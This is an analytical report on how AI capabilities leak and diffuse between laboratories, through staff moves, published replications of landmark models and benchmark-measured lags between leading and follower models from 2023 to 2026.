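The Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics in 1933, forcing many researchers to move for reasons unrelated to American research. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied the 26 dismissed chemists who went on to work in the United States. They compared patenting by American inventors in two groups of technology classes: 60 in which the émigrés worked and 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

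Because the émigrés might have ended up in fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and colleagues repeated the comparison using the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not they reached the United States. This raised the estimate to 71 percent. They think the first figure was too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. The effect shrank most when they allowed for trends already under way in each field.

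Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields. Established American inventors did not become more productive, and the émigrés' co-inventors became especially active only after 1940. The émigrés seem to have contributed more by teaching and attracting researchers than by transferring particular secrets, so a race model would count most of the increase as the follower's own research. The dismissals also damaged Germany, which had been ahead. Moser and colleagues cite work by Waldinger showing that German departments that lost scientists suffered large and lasting declines in research output. A follower that hires the leader's researchers therefore also reduces the leader's research staff, which does not happen when it copies a paper.

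Productivity data measure the combined effect of the secrets and the skill that recruits bring. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, followed workers between Danish manufacturing firms. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later, with gains equivalent to 0.35 percent a year for an average firm. The gains lasted several years and were larger when the recruits were more skilled or better educated, or had longer tenure.

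In German data, by contrast, *The productivity effects of worker mobility between heterogeneous firms* ranked workplaces by median wage and found that a workplace's productivity seemed to rise after it hired from lower-paying ones. This is probably because the better workers leave such firms to advance their careers. Such selection could produce a gain from hiring even if no knowledge moved, and it might explain some of the Danish result too.

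In a later paper, *The distribution of the gains from spillovers through worker mobility*, Stoyanov and Zubanov estimated that about two-thirds of the gain became extra profit for the hiring firm, a quarter went to its existing workers, and no more than 8 percent went to the recruits who brought the knowledge.

A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Michigan began enforcing these agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older statute. Matt Marx and colleagues reported in 2009 that inventors in Michigan then changed employers less often than inventors in states that still did not enforce them. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow specialities or firm-specific skills, who are also the people most likely to hold useful secrets. The study is good evidence that the law affects mobility, but it did not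 measure what rivals learned when inventors moved. California, where several leading AI developers are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements.

### Moves between AI laboratories

Researchers move often between the leading AI laboratories, but the best data count only the moves and do not measure how much knowledge they transfer. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that Anthropic had retained 80 percent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

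In August, Fortune (2026) reported more recent figures from the data firm Zeki. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures had fallen from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2. This ratio can fall without any increase in leakage, because it also falls when hiring slows. If a laboratory hires 120 people and loses 10 in one year, then hires 20 and loses 10 in a later year, its ratio drops from 12 to 2, but the same number of people leave with knowledge of its secrets.

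Staff move between leading laboratories as well as from leaders to followers. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the strongest developers when they recruited from DeepMind, so some moves probably helped laboratories that were already ahead. A single researcher can also connect several rivals. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported that Metz had left the start-up Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI earlier that year and had since moved to Meta.

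AI companies pay large sums to recruit researchers. Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, and he left for OpenAI less than two years later, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). The payment also covered a licence to the technology of his start-up, Character.AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the largest companies were offering less famous researchers cash packages in the high six and seven figures.

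A laboratory may pay this much for judgment, reputation or the ability to attract other recruits, so the pay doesn't measure the value of any secrets. But it suggests that AI researchers capture far more of the gain than the 8 percent in Denmark. If so, hiring is a costly way to imitate, even though the former employer receives nothing.

The staff of Chinese laboratories have had less contact with American laboratories than Samsung's team leaders did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Time at an American university is also very different from working at OpenAI. DeepSeek is therefore less likely to have depended on recruits from the leading American laboratories, although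 a single well-placed recruit could still have brought an important method.

Court cases document a few transfers in more detail. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. Such cases usually depend on copied files, so they leave out knowledge that employees simply remember. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that it is very hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones, which limits what an employer can prove about a remembered idea.

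None of this evidence on AI measures how hiring from a rival affects the capability of a laboratory's models. Researchers would need to estimate how much the models would have improved without the hires, which is difficult because laboratories tend to recruit heavily at the same time as they buy more computing power.

### A worked mobility hazard

Even modest turnover can expose a method quickly if many people know it. Suppose 20 people know a training method, 10 percent of staff leave each year, and one departure is enough to leak it. Assume also that people leave independently of one another and that the risk is constant through the year.

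Each person has a 0.90 chance of still being there after 12 months. The chance that all 20 are still there is 0.90²⁰, or 12 percent, so the chance that at least one has left and taken the method with them is 88 percent. After six months, that chance is 1 − 0.90¹⁰, or 65 percent. It passes 50 percent after about four months.

Leaving is not the same as joining a rival. The table applies the destinations of DeepMind's leavers to the same 20 people.

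| What one of the 20 does | Yearly chance per person | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the laboratory | 10 percent | 65 percent | 88 percent |
| Joins Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI | 6 percent | 46 percent | 71 percent |
| Joins Anthropic | 2.5 percent | 22 percent | 40 percent |
| Joins OpenAI | 1.4 percent | 13 percent | 25 percent |

The 10 percent annual departure rate is probably a little low. If SignalFire's retention rates describe the share of employees still there after two years, about 11 percent left Anthropic each year and 18 percent left OpenAI. At 18 percent, the chance that at least one person who knows the method has left within six months rises to 86 percent.

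Independence is the weakest assumption, because colleagues often leave together. By August 2026, four co-founders of Thinking Machines had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Clustered departures make it less likely that anyone leaves in a given year but more likely that a whole team does. In the extreme case where all 20 leave together or not at all, the chance that anyone leaves within 12 months falls from 88 to 10 percent.

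If one person can't reproduce the method alone and the rival needs three of the 20, the chance that at least three leave within a year is 32 percent, assuming they leave independently. The chance that at least three go to Anthropic is only about 1 percent, but it could be much higher if departures cluster.

A leader can reduce leakage more by restricting who knows the method than by slightly reducing turnover. If 20 people know it and 10 percent of staff leave each year, the chance that at least one of the 20 leaves within 12 months is 88 percent. A non-compete agreement that lowered yearly departures to 9 percent would reduce that chance only to 85 percent, whereas limiting the method to five people would reduce it to 41 percent. However, researchers who don't know about a method can't improve it.

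The hazard also gives a rough estimate of how much mobility could contribute to the diffusion rate, δ. In the table, the chance that the method reaches a particular rival is about 2 percent a month for OpenAI and 4 percent for Anthropic. If the whole capability gap consisted of methods like this one, and each arrived complete with the first recruit, mobility alone would close 2 to 4 percent of the gap each month. The figure would be lower if recruits kept their secrets or knew only part of a method, and higher if more than 20 people knew each method. This estimate also leaves out the time a follower needs to use what it has learned, including about three months for a new training run.

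## What it cost to replicate landmark AI results, from 2018

Researchers who replicate a published AI result often report how long the work took, how much computing it used and what they had to start with, none of which appears in data on staff moves. Replications are therefore the closest AI equivalent of Mansfield's survey of copied products, although most of the copiers were researchers or students who wanted to publish the copy rather than sell it.

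The table covers copies of four AI systems. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models that OpenAI announced in 2019 and 2020, and o1 is OpenAI's first reasoning model. The delay runs from the original's publication, and the costs are for computing in the main training run. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and "est." marks an outsider's estimate.

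| Copy | Original | Delay | Original's cost | Copy's cost | Result | What the copier had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | AlphaZero | 5 months (prototype), 14 months (paper) | 41 TPU-years | 74 GPU-years | Prototype beat professionals 20–0 | Papers |
| KataGo | AlphaZero | Under 3 years | 41 TPU-years | 1.4 GPU-years | Stronger than ELF OpenGo | Papers, earlier copies, new methods |
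| Leahy's model | GPT-2 | 4 months | $43,000 (est.) | A week on donated chips | Much worse | Paper |
| OpenGPT-2 | GPT-2 | 6 months | $43,000 (est.) | $50,000 | Similar on most tests | Paper, code from a similar model |
| nanochat | GPT-2 | 7 years | $43,000 (est.) | $73 | Slightly better | Seven years of public research |
| OPT-175B | GPT-3 | 23 months | $12 million (est.) | $1.7 million (est.) | Similar on 10 of 16 tasks | Paper, public training software |
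| BLOOM | GPT-3 | About 2 years | $12 million (est.) | $3.4 million grant (est.) | Probably worse | Paper, public training software |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 4 months | Undisclosed | $0.3 million, plus $5.6 million for the base model | Comparable | Proof that it was possible |
| Sky-T1 | o1 | 4 months | Undisclosed | $450 | Near an early o1 on some tests | Open-weight model, a teacher's outputs |

### What a paper leaves out

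For *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook had DeepMind's papers on AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, but not the code or the trained models. They found that the papers omitted several settings, including two constants that guide the program's search. They took some values from the AlphaGo Zero paper and chose others themselves. Their final training run, on 2,000 GPUs, reached superhuman strength after nine of its 16 days.

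*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years and that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years. The chips differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that the replication needed less computation. Facebook did save the years of research that led to AlphaZero, but DeepMind has not published what that research cost.

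Volunteers also copied AlphaGo Zero. In October 2017, a contributor to a computer-Go mailing list calculated in *Zero performance* that generating DeepMind's 29 million training games would take about 1,700 years on the contributor's own hardware, or 21 years if 80 volunteers with similar machines shared the work. Yet the volunteer project Leela Zero had a superhuman program by early 2019, according to Tian and colleagues. Estimates of how long a copy will take, made just after the original appears, can evidently be far too high.

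The early copies of GPT-2 show how much a replication can depend on details that a paper omits. As a student in Munich, Leahy (2019, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*) trained a model of the same size. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google lent him a machine more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week. OpenAI had not released its training code, so he had to guess some of the settings. On one test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109.5. He reported these scores in his *Addendum*, after he had announced a successful replication and OpenAI had helped him check it.

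Two months later, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling did better. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, kept most of its settings, and scored close to GPT-2 on most datasets. They also worked from OpenAI's paper and got no answer when they asked the company for details, so starting from working code probably explains much of their better result. Google again donated the computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

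That is slightly more than the usual figure for the original, $43,000, which did not come from OpenAI. Karpathy (2026) derives it in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* from a Reddit thread and a web page about the model, multiplying 32 TPUs by 168 hours and $8 an hour.

### Why OPT-175B cost less than GPT-3

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, giving it the same 175 billion parameters and largely following OpenAI's published settings (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months, and they changed settings during the run when it became unstable.

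*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. The ratio is 0.14, but little of the saving came from OpenAI's knowledge. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Both models have 175 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so each needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. Meta did nearly the same number of operations as OpenAI, but on newer chips that performed more operations per dollar.

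Zhang and colleagues report that OPT-175B had one seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. This is weaker independent support for the cost estimate than it appears, because some of the difference may reflect cleaner electricity. GPT-3's training used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). A later Meta paper, *LLaMA* (2023), assumes that OPT-175B's training took 34 days on 992 GPUs. If each GPU drew 400 watts and the data centre added 10 percent, the run used about 356 megawatt-hours, or 28 percent of GPT-3's total.

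Google saved a similar amount without trying to copy GPT-3. Its GLaM model came 18 months after GPT-3, had a different design and performed better. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that GPT-3 took 405 GPU-years to train and GLaM took 2.8 times fewer chip-years. It also reports that GLaM would have needed only half its training time to match GPT-3, which works out to about 72 chip-years. OPT-175B took about 92 chip-years, though on different chips.

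OPT-175B also provides a rare estimate of an imitation time ratio for AI. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's core team of 11 took 78 days from the start of the project to the trained model, and that OpenAI's team of 25 took 92 days. That gives a time ratio of 0.85, somewhat above Mansfield's average of 0.70. The calendar lag was 23 months, mostly because Meta started late; the project took less than three of those months.

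The copy was also not quite as good. It roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks when neither model saw any examples first, and its results on several others were erratic. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) argues that neither OPT-175B nor BLOOM reached the performance in OpenAI's paper. An international group trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer (*BLOOM*, 2022). The 2023 critique suggests several causes, including unstable training and the lack of a good filter for low-quality text. OpenAI had built such a filter but never published the details or the filtered data.

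Unlike teams copying GPT-3, those copying AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could train on much the same data as the original, because the known protein structures are in a public database. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's trained parameters in 2021 but not its training code. The OpenFold project rebuilt the code, trained a model from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing any code. Academics and companies worked from the description, and one copy, Boltz-1, reached similar accuracy in about six months.

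### Starting from code, weights or a teacher's answers

Each public copy reduces the compute needed for the next one. David Wu's Go program, KataGo, borrowed techniques from earlier copies of AlphaZero and added several new ones. It surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, a fiftieth of the compute ELF OpenGo had used. Treating KataGo as an imitation of AlphaZero would attribute these savings to knowledge leaked from DeepMind, when Wu and others invented the techniques that produced them.

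The cost of reproducing GPT-2 (1.6B) has also fallen. A July 2024 run cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). By January 2026, Karpathy needed three hours and $73 to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a run of 1.65 hours in March 2026, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price. Karpathy attributes the roughly 600-fold saving over the original training run to better chips, software, algorithms and data. The $73 excludes the trial runs that he and others made to find the recipe.

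Copies of reasoning models can also be cheap because someone else has already paid for most of the development. In January 2025, researchers at Berkeley released Sky-T1, which they made by training Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 17,000 worked answers, mostly from another Alibaba model. The training took 19 hours on eight GPUs and cost under $450. A few weeks later, another team made s1 by training the same base model on 1,000 questions with answers and reasoning from Google's Gemini, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Both teams reported scores near or above those of o1-preview, the first public version of o1, but only on selected tests, mainly in mathematics.

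Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by assuming ranges for prices and for how efficiently the chips are used, and values near the middle of those ranges give about $8 million. If the Berkeley team had needed to train its own base model, its computing bill would have been about 17,000 times higher. The $450 is still the right figure for a follower that can download such a model, but it doesn't measure what the follower would pay if nobody released one.

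A model's parameters do not show how its developer trained it. DeepSeek released R1's parameters and a paper on its methods in January 2025 but withheld the training data and code. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild them.

### Which costs to compare

Mansfield's ratio divides the full cost of imitation by the full cost of innovation, but AI developers usually disclose only the cost of the final training run, if anything. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. For OpenAI, Epoch AI counted as final only the runs that produced released versions, so the other 90 percent includes the trial runs that prepared for them.

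These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, which Denain and Wu could only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The ratio depends heavily on which costs it includes, as DeepSeek's figures show. In December 2024 the company reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. In 2025 it reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. OpenAI has not disclosed the cost of o1, so the table uses a hypothetical leader whose final training run cost $50 million. If that run accounted for 9.6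 percent of the leader's spending on research computing, the total was $521 million.

| What DeepSeek's cost includes | Amount | Ratio to leader's final run ($50 million) | Ratio to leader's research computing ($521 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning V3 into R1 | $0.3 million | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Training V3 as well | $5.9 million | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| Experiments too, at MiniMax's share | $26 million | 0.52 | 0.05 |
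| Experiments too, at OpenAI's share | $61 million | 1.22 | 0.12 |

The highest ratio in the table is about 2,000 times the lowest, though all eight describe the same two projects. A ratio is useful only if both costs cover the same things. Comparing final training runs gives 0.12, and comparing total research computing gives 0.05 to 0.12. A modeller who divided DeepSeek's $5.9 million by everything the leader spent would get 0.011 and underestimate the cost of imitation by a factor of four to ten. Even the consistent ratios leave out salaries, and they assign the cost of all a developer's experiments to one model, though the results may help several.

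Rethink Priorities estimated total computing costs of $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B, Meta's copy. The ratio is 0.12, close to the 0.14 for the final runs. The two ratios are close because the estimates assume that both companies spent a similar multiple of the final run in total, so the agreement doesn't show that the choice of denominator doesn't matter. The multiple, about three with a range of two to five, is based on one researcher's judgment and one expert's opinion. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI implies a multiple of about ten. If OpenAI spent ten times the cost of its final run to develop GPT-3 and Meta spent three and a half times the cost of its own to copy it, the ratio would be 6/120, or 0.05.

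### Failed copies and donated computing

Researchers seldom publish failed replications. Leahy's is known because he first believed it had succeeded. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model that performed worse. If half of all attempts fail after spending as much as the successful ones, the cost per success is twice the reported cost, and OPT-175B's ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.28. The true failure rate is unknown, and teams that give up early spend less than teams that finish.

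Donated computing also makes copies look cheaper than they were. Leahy spent €600–800, about 2 percent of the estimated cost of GPT-2, but he used a more powerful machine than OpenAI did for about as long, so at list prices his copy would have cost at least as much as the original. He was also not paid for his 200 hours of work. The list price is the better figure for a race model, since a company competing with OpenAI would be unlikely to get free use of Google's chips.

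### Knowing that it can be done

A leader that publishes nothing about its methods still reveals that they work, which can spare a follower some experiments. Knowing that the methods work may matter even more to a company deciding whether to start.

Suppose there are five possible methods, each costing $10 million to test, and a 30 percent chance that one of them works. A success would be worth $60 million. A developer that tests them one at a time will spend $30 million on average if one works, because it will need three tests on average, and $50 million if none does. The expected cost is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50, or $44 million, for an expected gain of only $18 million, so a cautious company stays out. Once a rival has succeeded, the same company can expect to spend $30 million for a certain $60 million, even if it doesn't know which method the rival used.

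The follower now spends as much as the leader could have expected to spend on a successful search. Its imitation cost ratio is 1.00, so there appears to be no leakage, yet it would not have started without the leader's example. In a race model, that example would raise the follower's own research, *a*, by leading it to spend more. Better security would not prevent this, but the leader could delay it by not releasing the product.

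Published scores also help copiers notice when something has gone wrong. Leahy discovered that his model was defective by comparing its scores with GPT-2's. OpenAI had no such scores to compare against when it trained the original.

GPT-3 offers some evidence of how strongly a demonstration can affect rivals. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Much of that work was parallel, since DeepMind was already scaling up its language models when GPT-3 came out, but one of its researchers told Rethink Priorities that GPT-3 had given the effort more momentum internally. Google probably had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 after seeing it. Both companies had read the GPT-3 paper, and Rethink Priorities attributes the difference in their timing mainly to how much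 attention each was paying to large language models.

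## How far follower AI models trail the leaders, 2023 to 2026

Replications show how soon someone can copy a single result. To find out how far a follower's best model trails overall, researchers calculate the calendar lag, which is the time between its release and the release of the earliest leading model with a test score at least as high.

China's Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the scores Epoch AI published that May, OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has 150.00, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.45. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore the first leading model to pass Kimi K2.6's level, so the calendar lag is 153 days, or 5.0 months. Counting from GPT-5, a leading model that scored below Kimi K2.6, would give a lag of 8.4 months.

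The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement, because a follower's lag grows until it releases a better model. By 28 May, the same model was 6.3 months behind. Researchers who measure only on release days get shorter lags than those who average over the whole year.

### Why a small score gap can be many months

Newspapers more often report the score gap on a single day. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, had a score of 157.73. Kimi K2.6 trailed it by 6.1 points, or 3.9 percent. That gap looks small, but it corresponds to the same five-month lag.

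The percentage also depends on Epoch AI's scale, which is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets GPT-5's score at 150, and zero has no special meaning. If it subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 10.6 percent, but the lag would still be five months.

Press reports of the gap between Chinese and American models varied widely in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. In December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January.

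Part of that last change probably comes from the new version of the index, which gives 60 percent of the weight to non-public questions. Chinese models tend to do worse on those. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

Rankings change just as fast. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

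### The Epoch AI series

No single test can compare models from 2023 with models from 2026, because the tests that were hard in 2023 are now too easy to separate the best models. The ECI instead combines results from many tests, giving each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, with the values chosen to best fit all the results. A new model can then get a score even if it never took the old tests.

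The scores change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.16 in the October 2025 version and 147.27 in the May 2026 version. Leading models gained about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so that three-point change is equivalent to nearly three months of progress. Comparing a follower's score from one version of the index with a leader's from another is therefore unreliable.

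Epoch AI has mostly compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. In a 2024 study, it estimated that open models trailed by about a year or more. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, took about 14 months to match GPT-4. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and a score gap of about seven points. The lag varied widely over that period. In mid-2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

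For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. This is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well within the earlier study's interval and the method had changed from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by roughly eight points, and OpenAI released them 8.5 months apart, so a lag of four months looks surprisingly short. One reason is that Epoch AI counts statistical ties as matches. It redraws the benchmark results at random many times, recomputes both models' scores, and counts the open model as caught up if it beats a past leader in at least 5 percent of the redraws. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score on the original results, the lag rose to six months.

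This rule favours followers with uncertain scores. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or from a little below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's. A follower with the same ability but more test results would have a narrower interval, and so might have a longer lag.

Later estimates of the lag for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for a furniture-assembly test in September 2026 and six to seven months for the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October. These tests cover much less than the full index, so the rise from four months to seven does not show that open models fell further behind overall.

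### One model with five different lags

DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 Pro model in April 2026, and estimates of its lag behind the leading models range from two to eight months. Several of these estimates come from government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Who measured DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
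| CAISI, from DeepSeek's published scores | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek | Reasoning and agent tasks | 3–6 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Attack on a simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap and notes that it is broadly consistent with outside estimates of a seven-month American lead.

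CAISI (2026) combined its benchmarks with a method borrowed from school examinations, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty (here δ has nothing to do with the diffusion rate). CAISI then puts ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 22 percent of the time.

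The separate results show where the eight months come from.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | Public | 97 percent | 92 percent | 100 percent |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 percent | 91 percent | 96 percent |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74 percent | 79 percent | 81 percent |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 32 percent | 46 percent | 71 percent |
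| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46 percent | 63 percent | 79 percent |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44 percent | 60 percent | 78 percent |

All three models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so an index made only of such tests would show hardly any lag. Developers can also tune a model to a public test by training it on the questions or on very similar tasks. They cannot easily do this with a private benchmark, because its questions are unpublished. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 points behind on the private one.

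Tuning is probably not the whole explanation. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite an entire program in another language, which is a different skill from fixing a reported fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the cyber test, even though that test is public.

The same pattern appeared with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its cyber ability equal to that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. The model scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

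### Public tests, private tests and the mix of skills

A broader comparison from around May 2026 covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long it took an open model to reach each one after the first closed model did. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

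The private figure could be somewhat too high. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can make an open model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which might have helped its models cross thresholds early. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented machines and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found an eight-month lag, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

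Even within one subject, the measured lag can depend on which test is used. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 on two cyber benchmarks. On finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8, so an index that used only this test would show no lag. On building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5.

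Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test of building attacks on browser software, it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

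In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) observes that the skills the industry cares about change every 12 to 18 months. Leading laboratories are now moving into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are harder to get and good tests are scarce. A follower may therefore catch up on last year's skills just as the leaders pull ahead on new ones that benchmarks do not yet measure. He also thinks that Chinese laboratories pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than the leading American ones, though he considers their models strong.

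### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models are catching up. They divided recent history into three eras, each with its own tests, and timed how long open models took to match the first leading model of each era. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the delay halves with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first era.

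The halving depends on some debatable choices. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' agent tests, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is only about 30 percent less than 8.5 months. The 8.5-month figure is also debatable, because the original R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. If 4.3 months is the starting point, the delay has not fallen since the reasoning era. Cloutier and colleagues add that they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

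Their target is also easy to match. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The measure is useful for estimating how long a new type of model stays exclusive, but a follower can quickly match the first model of an era and still be far behind the best one.

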